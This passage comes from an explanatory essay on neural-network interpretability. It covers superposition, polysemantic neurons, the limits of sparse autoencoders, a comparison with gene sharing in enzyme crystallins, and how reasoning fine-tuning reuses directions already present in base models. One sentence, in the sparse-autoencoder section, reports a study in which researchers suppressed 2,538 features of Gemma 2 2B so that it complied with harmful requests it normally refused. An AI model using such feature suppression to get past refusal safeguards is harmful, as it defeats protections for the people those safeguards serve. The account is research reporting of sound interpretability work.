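8m² ≥ 18,500,000, so m ≥ 1,520

In general, the width needed to compute ANDs grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of ANDs. The width needed only to store features, with a fixed number active at once, grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million roughly doubles the width needed for storage but multiplies the width needed to compute ANDs by about 45.

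The argument applies to a network that must be able to learn any member of a large family of tasks. A single fixed task may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features by connecting each neuron to a random selection of them. The neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of its features are. A readout estimates a particular AND by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both of its features. Other active features also trigger some of these neurons, but the error stays small if few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues point out that the layer width in the proof includes a factor of about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem gives little information about networks of practical size.

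Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers in their design, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains.

Showing that training finds such solutions has been harder. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task had accidentally mixed the features slightly, and that the network's advantage vanished without this mixing.

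Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing and changed how training measured errors. When training used squared errors, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When it used the fourth power of errors, which gives large errors much more weight, the network learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Shi and colleagues, who review all three studies, conclude that sharing depends on the task, what training rewards and the number of neurons.

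Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable readout can recover every pairwise AND of the input features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe could therefore detect a combination of features that no later part of the network uses.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and attribute it to the random weights at the start of training.

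Before training, one neuron may by chance respond to two unrelated features more strongly than any other neuron does. If training favours having few active neurons, each feature tends to become concentrated in the neuron that responded to it most strongly at the start, so both end up in the same one. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing its strongest neuron. We should therefore expect about 32 such pairs, even though there are four neurons for every feature.

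About half of these collisions should last. If the two features have the same sign on the neuron, each feature's readout also responds to the other, and training tends to move one of them elsewhere. If they have opposite signs, the neuron holds f₁ − f₂, as in the earlier example, and ReLU readouts separate them without error unless both are active, so there is little pressure during training to move either one. This holds only if the features rarely occur together. Otherwise, the errors would be frequent enough for training to separate them.

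Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron responding to both river banks and savings banks might be responding to the word "bank". Researchers have to rule out shared spelling before they count the two meanings as unrelated features. Nobody has yet measured how much superposition, rotation and accident each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a large trained model.

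### When overlap helps

The calculations so far assume that features are independent, but in real text many features occur together. Prieto and colleagues studied this by training small networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The direction for "December" overlapped positively with the one for "Christmas", so the reading for "Christmas" rose when "December" appeared. Passages that mention one often mention the other, so this interference usually made the reading more accurate.

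The networks also grouped related words together and arranged the months in a circle, with neighbouring months close together. The groups were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when the researchers used weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training. Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing the size of the weights each solution needs. If a network keeps every feature distinct and uses ReLU to remove interference, the squares of its weights must add up to roughly the number of features, here 10,000. If it exploits patterns that many words share, they need to add up only to the number of dimensions, here 200.

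The drawback is that the reading for a feature depends partly on which features usually occur together. A passage about December that never mentions Christmas may still raise the reading for Christmas, although subtracting a small amount before applying ReLU can remove the error. Vompa gives the opposite case, "Christmas in July", where the network has to recognise an unfamiliar combination without the usual support from December.

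*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share them only to save space, which works because the two topics rarely appear in the same text. Features for the days of the week might share them because the network needs to represent the order of the days. Separating the features would be useful in the first case but would discard meaningful structure in the second.

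### What sparse autoencoders recover

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but they have to discover them in a trained language model. Since 2023, their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first network's activations. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, using a linear step followed by ReLU. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each number by a learned direction and adding up the results. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of the numbers. The penalty leaves most of the numbers at zero, so the decoder rebuilds each activation vector from only a few learned directions.

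The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million learned directions. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

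Many of the directions had recognisable meanings. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Others corresponded to errors in computer code, sarcasm and deception. When the researchers changed the value along such a direction, the model's output changed in a way that fitted the direction's meaning. But they warned against reading too much into the deception feature, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

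The autoencoders also left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. About 65 per cent of the directions in the largest one were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million active directions. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully described the model's computation.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

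By 2026, researchers had found several reasons to doubt that the learned directions are the model's own features. One is that the autoencoder's training objective can favour merging two features into one. Suppose two features at right angles are always active together, each with the value 1. Two separate directions of length one would give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction of length one halfway between them would rebuild the activations just as accurately with a value of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41.

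*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that such mixing depends on how often two features are active together, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that are each active on 90 per cent of inputs will both be active on 81 per cent, which may be enough to favour merging them into one direction. Trying to be accurate and sparse at once also causes the opposite error, in which one feature is split across several learned directions. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate directions and autoencoders that learn different features when training starts from different random weights.

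An autoencoder can score well and still have these problems. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. The autoencoder still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the texts that most strongly activated a random direction shared a recognisable theme about as often as those for a trained neuron. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

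Standard autoencoders may also miss features that the language model can recover. Their encoder makes a single estimate, which Vompa argues limits them to what a linear readout can recover. A language model can refine an estimate over many layers, so it could pack its features more tightly than a linear readout could handle. Vompa proposes an alternative that repeatedly compares its estimate with the activations and adjusts it to account for whatever is left unexplained.

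One behaviour may depend on a very large number of learned directions. Ivanov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in which researchers had to switch off 2,538 autoencoder features to make the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refused. When they suppressed some features, previously inactive ones became active as backups.

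## Which parts of the two systems correspond

Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, compared genes with neurons in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). One short entry pairs pleiotropy, in which a gene has several unrelated effects, with polysemanticity, in which a neuron does several unrelated things. Olah thought researchers might learn about one from the other, but the entry doesn't develop the idea. He called the post a rough note, advised readers to take its analogies "with a big grain of salt", and said he was a lay person in biology.

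The caution was sensible, because the note gives the gene more than one counterpart. It pairs genes with neurons, but elsewhere it pairs them with features, since training may select among features as evolution selects among genes. It also pairs DNA with a network's weights. Each pairing suits its own purpose, but the three can't all hold in one comparison.

Pleiotropy is also too broad a term here. Phenylketonuria has many symptoms, but they all follow from the loss of one enzyme activity. The equivalent neuron would respond to a single feature and influence many outputs, so it would not count as polysemantic. ε-Crystallin is a better comparison because its gene, its protein and its expression each have a counterpart in a network.

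### A gene and a neuron

Researchers can count genes and neurons and remove them one at a time, and removing just one can have several effects. But a gene is a stored instruction, while a neuron is part of the running computation and produces a new number for every token.

The weights are the stored part of a network, so they are a better match for DNA. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text, but each position has its own activations. Similarly, heart and lens cells share a genome but make different proteins.

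A polysemantic neuron also differs from a shared protein in that it may hold only part of the representation of a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that represented any of more than 100 features. In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and the models represented a phrase such as "social security" by a combination of these neurons. A high value from only one of them did not give a later layer enough information to identify the phrase.

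A polysemantic neuron represents several things, so its activation alone can leave unclear which one is present. An enzyme crystallin has no such ambiguity, because it is one protein with two uses. In ducks, for example, the same protein bends light in the lens and converts pyruvate. Pairing genes with neurons obscures this difference.

### A protein and a feature direction

A feature direction with several readouts is a closer match for the protein, because one value serves several purposes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 and converts 14 into February, although it represents the months in a circle and could have moved around that instead. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of their layer, do the addition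 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, explains how these neurons add. The model represents a number by its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and a few larger numbers, and stores each remainder as a position on a circle. For 6 + 8, one group of neurons computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and so on.

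To show that the tasks share the result, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between prompts. When they moved the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved a sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition, the model gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never named a month. The prompt therefore determines whether later layers turn the value into a number or a month.

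The readout can also fail while the shared part works. The model often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. In 63 per cent of transplants from wrongly answered questions, the model had computed the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) but failed to convert it to the right month. The same kind of evidence shows that cytochrome c has two functions, because a mutant can lose one and keep the other.

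The match with ε-crystallin is still imperfect. The neurons perform addition in all four tasks, whereas ε-crystallin's two functions, bending light and converting pyruvate, are unrelated. The neurons are therefore more like an enzyme that serves several metabolic pathways. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

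Some neurons that look polysemantic may fit this pairing as well, because a neuron that represents the word "bank" for later layers to interpret has one content with two uses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested nine language models on 407 words with more than one meaning. The same word used in two senses produced more overlap in neuron activity than two different words with the same meaning. For neurons that a standard score marked as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. The text was chosen for its ambiguous words, so this figure would be lower in general.

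### Expression and activity

The duck's ancestors recruited lactate dehydrogenase by making more of it in the lens. The closest counterpart in a network is a direction that becomes active, or more strongly active, in a new context. The lens needed no other change, because any dissolved protein bends light, but the direction has no effect in the new context unless some later part of the network uses it there.

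A direction can also gain a use without its activity changing, if a later layer starts to read a value that was already present. Proteins can gain functions in a similar way. *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"* describes a hypothetical blood protein that happens to gain a binding site for a protein on the surface of cells. The surface protein is now a receptor, although only the blood protein has changed.

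The same chapter describes another route, in which a new binding site arises from random changes to parts of a protein that aren't needed for its main job. It suggests that something like this happened to α-enolase, which also appears on cell surfaces, where its last amino acid lets it bind the blood protein plasminogen.

| What changes | In a protein | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the shared part is present, and how much | A promoter mutation raises expression in the lens | A direction becomes active in new contexts |
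| What uses the shared part | Another protein gains a site that binds to it | A later layer gains a readout of the direction |
| The shared part itself | A mutation replaces an amino acid | Training rotates the direction |

Only a change to the shared part can directly disrupt the old use in its old setting. Expression therefore corresponds to when a direction is active, while the choice of binding partner is closer to when the direction is read.

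### Attention heads as a hard case

It can be hard to tell whether a component has several contents or several uses. An attention head scores the earlier tokens in a text and copies information from those with high scores. The same head often seems to do different things in different texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined two such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and reached opposite conclusions about them.

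Earlier research had found that one of the heads helps to measure the length of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it also link the two pieces of a split year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's activations formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, so this head does seem to hold several contents.

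The other head was known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions. It was also active in many other texts, including dialogues and examples of sentiment labelling, and in every case it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The features that marked this content differed from case to case and were nearly at right angles in the model's activations, but the head's weights brought them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour with many uses, as an enzyme crystallin is one protein with two uses. They are not fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and could not describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

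Their doubt exposes a weakness in the distinction between contents and uses, because a vague enough description can turn any collection of behaviours into one. Luger and colleagues suggest testing the line-length head more strictly by building three heads, each with one of its behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original. If that worked, the original head would resemble the product of a gene fusion, such as the yeast enzyme that makes vitamin B1.

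An attention head can have several behaviours without superposition because it can write the output of each in a different direction. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers can distinguish its meanings only by using the outputs of other neurons. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-length head uses a different direction for each of its behaviours.

Surveys of many heads don't settle how common each kind is. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads had several unrelated roles. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excluded attention that had no function, then sorted the remaining attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B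 into twelve operations. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of this remaining attention. But a head like the one that copies relevant content would appear to have several roles in both surveys, because one general operation can involve many features and several categories of token.

Some heads have a single well-understood function that many tasks use. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives the example of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

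The apparent amount of sharing also depends on the size of the units examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the parts of five models that mattered most for each of six tasks. When the parts were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, removing those important for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as the task itself. With single neurons, removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. Li and Subramani note that two tasks may share a block because it performs a general operation or because each task uses different features inside it, much as two diseases can both damage the liver without involving the same enzyme.

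An attention head may not be the right unit to compare with a protein. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that one computation can be spread over several heads while each head takes part in several computations. Proteins have physical boundaries, but researchers have to work out where the shared part of a network begins and ends.

### Costs in use and costs under change

Sharing one structure can cause harm when both functions are active at once. An enzyme that fills the lens can tie up a cofactor that the cell's metabolism needs, and two active features with overlapping directions distort each other's readings. Attention heads have a similar limit because each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.9 on one token leaves 0.1 for all the others.

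*Successor Heads* (2023) describes an attention head that could have this problem. It promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Second" after "First", and it also promotes acronyms. Both "Second" and "FLC" are possible continuations after "the First Limited Corporation", so both behaviours can apply to the same text.

This drawback shrinks quickly if the two functions are rarely needed together, as with two rare features that share one dimension. The duck gets a similar advantage from using the protein in separate tissues. Its heart needs the enzyme's activity but far less of the protein than the lens does, so the heart doesn't contain the large amount that could tie up cofactors in the lens.

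Researchers can bring back interference between features by forcing a direction to an unusually high value. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites studies in which steering a model along one feature also affected others.

Sharing does a different kind of harm when the shared part changes. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on one weight, w, and never occur in the same input. A works best when w = 1 and B when w = 3, and each task's error is half the squared distance between w and its best value for that task.

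Error of A = ½(w − 1)²

Error of B = ½(w − 3)²

If training has equal numbers of examples of tasks A and B, w settles at 2, with an error of 0.5 on each task. Further training on A alone moves w to 1, which reduces A's error to zero and raises B's to 2, even though the two tasks have never interfered in use. Adaptive conflict has the same form, since the amino acid changes that seem to have suited the duck's lens are also in its heart enzyme.

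This conflict can harm a task more when that task is rare. If B supplies only 1 per cent of the training examples, w settles at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, which leaves almost no error on A and an error of about 1.96 on B. The average error over all examples is small only because B is rare. If both tasks worked best at the same value of w, there would be no conflict, however common each task was.

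*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) reports related effects in small networks that learned several tasks in turn. Each task had its own features, so no example contained features from different tasks, though training replayed some old examples. Features with weak representations and heavy overlap lost the most strength. Strong representations held up better even when they overlapped with many others. Features that were active less often also overlapped more, so although rarity makes sharing less harmful in use, it can expose more features to damage when training continues. The evidence for the role of strength comes from an equation fitted to toy networks, and large models may behave differently.

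Neurons that represent ambiguous words in language models are a more direct example. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that removing neurons that responded to both senses of "match" harmed the model's handling of each sense about equally. When the researchers edited what a model knew about one sense of a word, editing only the neurons that distinguished the senses protected the other sense slightly better than editing all the neurons. Li and Subramani warn that edits to weights used by many tasks could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

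### Why parts come to be shared

Polysemantic neurons and enzyme crystallins can also have different causes. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions has to make some of their directions overlap. In complex organisms, by contrast, saving genes is unlikely to matter much, though it could matter greatly in viruses, according to *Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"*. A lack of room for another gene is not why ducks reused lactate dehydrogenase as a lens crystallin.

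Accident helps explain how sharing starts in both systems, through random starting weights in a network and random mutations in a protein. The sharing then persists if the new use helps, or if it does too little harm for training or selection to remove it.

ε-Crystallin owes its second job mainly to availability. Lens cells already made a suitable enzyme, so a change in expression was enough. The addition neurons in Llama may have gained their extra uses in the same way, since a network that can already add only has to learn to convert August into 8 and 14 into February. Goodfire offers a different explanation, that a model has a limited number of parameters and so training favours reusing them for related tasks.

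If models use the same machinery for months and sums because they have too few parameters, larger models should develop separate machinery, but if they use it because it is available, larger models should keep sharing it. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons in general and found that as models grew, some features gained dedicated neurons, others split into finer features, and many changed little.

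To call the addition neurons recruited in the biological sense, researchers would also have to show that the neurons added ordinary numbers before they did calculations with months. Feucht and colleagues studied a finished model, so the neurons could have learned all their tasks together. Biologists have to infer such an order from living species, but researchers can save copies of a network during training and check which task the neurons learned first.

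### Where the comparison fails

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error, whereas mutations are random and natural selection acts on their results. If training changes a shared direction, it can therefore correct the affected readouts in the same step, while birds would need a second helpful mutation. But training can make these corrections only if its examples include the old uses.

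Narrow fine-tuning is riskier than gene recruitment in one respect. A duck needs its heart in every generation, so selection continues to act on the enzyme's old function while the lens changes. Fine-tuning on one task includes no such check on the others. In the calculation with two tasks, B's error rose to 2 because training included no examples of B to counteract the change.

Gene duplication, which supplies a complete working copy in one step, also has no close equivalent in ordinary training. A feature in a small network can appear as several finer features in a larger one. Olah considered comparing this to genome duplication, but the comparison seemed weak to him because the finer features emerge from training without any copying.

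Copying a neuron would not by itself separate its two uses, because two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and stay identical unless something such as random noise makes them differ. A network may instead have spare dimensions into which training can gradually move one of two conflicting uses. That could relieve the conflict as gene duplication does, but the new direction would have to be useful, or at least harmless, at every stage.

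### Can the analogy predict anything?

A sceptic could say that the comparison is too loose to predict anything, because almost any result would fit if we can choose freely which parts correspond. Reused parts cause trouble in many systems, including computer programs, and the calculation with two tasks didn't depend on biology.

The last point is right, so some predictions would lend the analogy little support even if confirmed. The analogy is mainly useful for suggesting questions that biologists have already learned to ask, such as whether a part has a second function that nobody has tested for. It also has to be stated so that evidence could contradict it. The predictions below assume that a protein corresponds to a feature direction with several readouts, and that the protein's expression corresponds to when the direction is active.

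| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training for a new use first strengthens existing directions or makes them active in new contexts | The new behaviour depends mainly on directions that were absent before training |
| The old uses of a direction continue after it gains a new one | The old uses usually disappear as the new one develops |
| Changing a direction for one use affects its other uses, even if they never occur together | Large changes leave the other uses intact without any training on them |
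| Blocking one readout can remove one use and spare the others | The uses can't be separated by any intervention |
| Uses that conflict move to separate directions if training includes both and the layer has room, while compatible uses stay together | Separation is unrelated to conflict |

The prediction about existing directions has some support. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B sharpened the circles it already used to represent numbers. This is a fairly easy case, because the model had a good way to add before fine-tuning.

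The prediction that changes will spread to other uses follows from shared weights alone. The prediction about conflict draws most on crystallins, because if crowding were the only reason for sharing, any two uses should separate once there was room. Ducks still use one lactate dehydrogenase gene for both heart and lens, although gene duplication could have separated the jobs. A researcher could test whether conflict affects separation in networks by training them on pairs of tasks that share a direction, varying how much the tasks' demands on it conflict while keeping spare room constant.

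## How fine-tuning puts an existing representation to a new use

In the guinea pig, one extra promoter was enough to turn a metabolic enzyme into a lens protein. Fine-tuning could give a feature direction a new use by activating it in new circumstances, adding a readout or rotating it. Measurements can help distinguish these routes. The best evidence comes from language models that have learned to reason at length, and concerns abilities such as checking their own work.

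### Three routes to a new use

Suppose a model represents doubt along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and uses it to write hesitant dialogue. After fine-tuning, the model also rechecks its own arithmetic when something looks doubtful.

Before fine-tuning, the value along the direction may have stayed near zero during arithmetic, where it now reaches 2.6. In that case, later layers already responded to a high value by rechecking, and fine-tuning only had to raise the value during arithmetic. Alternatively, the value may always have reached 2.6 during arithmetic, and fine-tuning added the weights that later layers needed to use it for rechecking.

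Fine-tuning could also rotate the direction, say to (0.8, 0.6). Researchers measure rotation by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the old and new directions when both have length one. Here the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a readout along the old direction would still recover 96 per cent of the value, compared with half at a similarity of 0.5.

| Route | Measured on the same text before and after | Effect of adding the original direction to activations |
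|---|---|---|
| Activity in new circumstances | The value rises where it used to be low | The new behaviour appears even in the original model |
| Added readout | The value stays much the same | The new behaviour appears only in the fine-tuned model |
| Rotation | Directions estimated separately in the two models differ | The effect in the fine-tuned model is weaker than that of the new direction |

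The last column describes steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. The other comparison requires both models to process the same text, because a fine-tuned model generates different text, which would by itself change the activations. The routes can also occur together.

### A direction that comes before "Wait"

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They often break off, write "Wait" and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its developers made it by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by a larger model.

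The researchers collected 300 pieces of the reasoning model's writing and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark where it backtracked. They ran both the base model and the reasoning model on this text and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they took the average activations shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over all the text. The difference is a direction along which activations tend to be higher when backtracking is about to happen.

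The most effective direction came from the tokens 13 to 8 positions before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the direction could still influence whether it does.

The directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional layers typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the base model clearly represents something similar. But the two directions are still about 42 degrees apart. Fine-tuning may have rotated the direction somewhat, although errors in estimating the two directions would also lower the similarity.

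When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations, the reasoning model produced "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The reasoning model's own direction had about as strong an effect. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning added a readout.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations. Directions for other steps, such as deduction or setting up the problem, had much weaker effects. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, but by much less. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait". Directions from later layers do, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

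The direction's function in the base model is still unknown. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract that the base and reasoning models use differently. The direction is active in much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it, so they think it is one of several signals that work together. They present the result as an existence proof from a single model.

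The duck's lens protein is a more complete case, because biologists knew what lactate dehydrogenase did before they found it in the lens, whereas only the second use of this direction is known. To show that the direction has two uses, researchers would have to find out what the base model uses it for and check that the reasoning model still uses it that way. The base model's failure to backtrack should also be checked, since the score counted only two words and would miss a change of approach that began with other words.

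### Learning when to use an ability

If a base model can already carry out the steps of good reasoning, training may only have to teach it when to take each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. They then trained a steering vector for each kind to push the base model towards that kind of step.

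Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model only determines when to steer it. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

On a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, one small base model got 51.9 per cent right, its reasoning version 74.7 and the hybrid 68.1. The hybrid therefore recovered about 71 per cent of the gap:

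(68.1 − 51.9) ÷ (74.7 − 51.9) ≈ 0.71

Results depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. Four models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it writes itself. Their hybrids recovered 76 per cent of the gap on average while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Four others were trained with distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's writing, and their hybrids recovered only about 8 per cent of the gap. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, and reach similar accuracy.

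| Reasoning model | How it learned | Gap recovered on GSM8K | Gap recovered on MATH500, a harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

The reinforcement-learning result resembles a change in gene expression. The base model's weights stay the same, as the enzyme does when a new promoter raises its production, and the new performance comes from using existing abilities at the right moments. This fits the training method, since reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. A distilled model, by contrast, has to imitate steps it might never have taken by itself.

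The hybrid may get too much help, because the reasoning model runs beside it throughout and the steering vectors were trained to reproduce that model's next token. Venhoff and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the method for two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, which recover about 77 per cent with the full method. When the kind of step was chosen at random, recovery fell to between 20 and 28 per cent. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. The particular directions therefore matter, but the test shows only that the base model can respond to them, not that it uses them by itself.

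Ward and colleagues studied one of the distilled pairs, and its hybrid recovered almost nothing. That fits their finding that no amount of steering made the base model backtrack. Distillation seems to have added something the base model lacked, perhaps the readout. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a broader change. It divides a model's reasoning into a sequence of internal states and finds that fine-tuning reorganises how the model moves between them. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that learned only when to take each step would also move between steps differently.

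### One added vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tried a much more restricted kind of fine-tuning. They froze all of a model's weights and trained one vector per layer, which they added to that layer's activations for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, reached 0.745. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA trained 9.2 million parameters, compared with about 40,000 for the constant vectors.

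A constant vector is the same for every question, so the frozen model must work out the different answers. The vector doesn't change any readout's weights, but it can activate a readout that was unused. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 5) and x never exceeds 3, so the neuron is never active. Adding a constant 4 to its input turns this into ReLU(x − 1), which is active whenever x exceeds 1. The layer has gained a working readout of x with no change to its weights, so the first two routes can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

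The method works only after the model has gained the ability in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Gröger and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo-2-7B on 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of them, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41.

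Success with a constant vector still doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Constant vectors learned an arbitrary lookup table as well as LoRA did, and no model could have learned that table in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues therefore count an ability as pre-existing only if the constant vector also works on inputs outside its training data.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not work the same way, even if a constant vector can match its results. When the researchers kept only the part of LoRA's effect that was the same for every input, the model retained 85 per cent of the improvement on the 17 tasks. When they removed only that part, it still retained 61 per cent, so either part could produce much of the improvement without the other.

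### Do the directions move?

A layer's weight matrix can be broken down into a sum of simple operations:

Wx = σ₁u₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂u₂(v₂ · x) + …

Each term takes the component of the input x along one direction, v, multiplies it by a strength, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning hardly rotates the strongest directions (those with the largest σ) in both language and vision models. When they put the original directions back into a fine-tuned language model, its performance barely fell, whereas substituting random directions severely reduced it. Swapping the 30 strongest directions between models fine-tuned for different tasks also made little difference.

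They then adapted a model by freezing all the directions and training only a small block of strengths, 0.2 per cent of the parameters. The model performed about as well as models adapted by other methods that train few parameters. The block also contains entries that connect one term's v to another term's u, so a layer could read along v₁ and write along u₂. That would give an existing direction a new effect, which is closer to adding a readout than to increasing the direction's activity.

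The directions of a weight matrix are not feature directions, though. A single direction may mix many features, and a rare feature may depend mainly on the weaker directions. Yu and colleagues also found that the directions are stable mainly because fine-tuning changes the weights little relative to their original size.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, tried to measure how far training rotates concepts. They took the average direction of a model's activations over many examples of a concept and compared it before and after training. Reinforcement learning on questions about pictures rotated these averages by about 13 degrees in the last layer they tracked (a cosine of 0.974) and hardly at all in earlier layers. But this measure may miss a lot of rotation. In the language part of the model, the region they fitted to a concept contained unrelated pictures almost as often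 as pictures of the concept, so the average direction may mostly reflect what all the activations have in common. That shared part could stay still while individual features rotated.

### When the starting representation is poor

Fine-tuning can reuse a representation only if pretraining has produced a suitable one. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks never saw a map, but they could form one internally. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and they all finished with nearly the same error.

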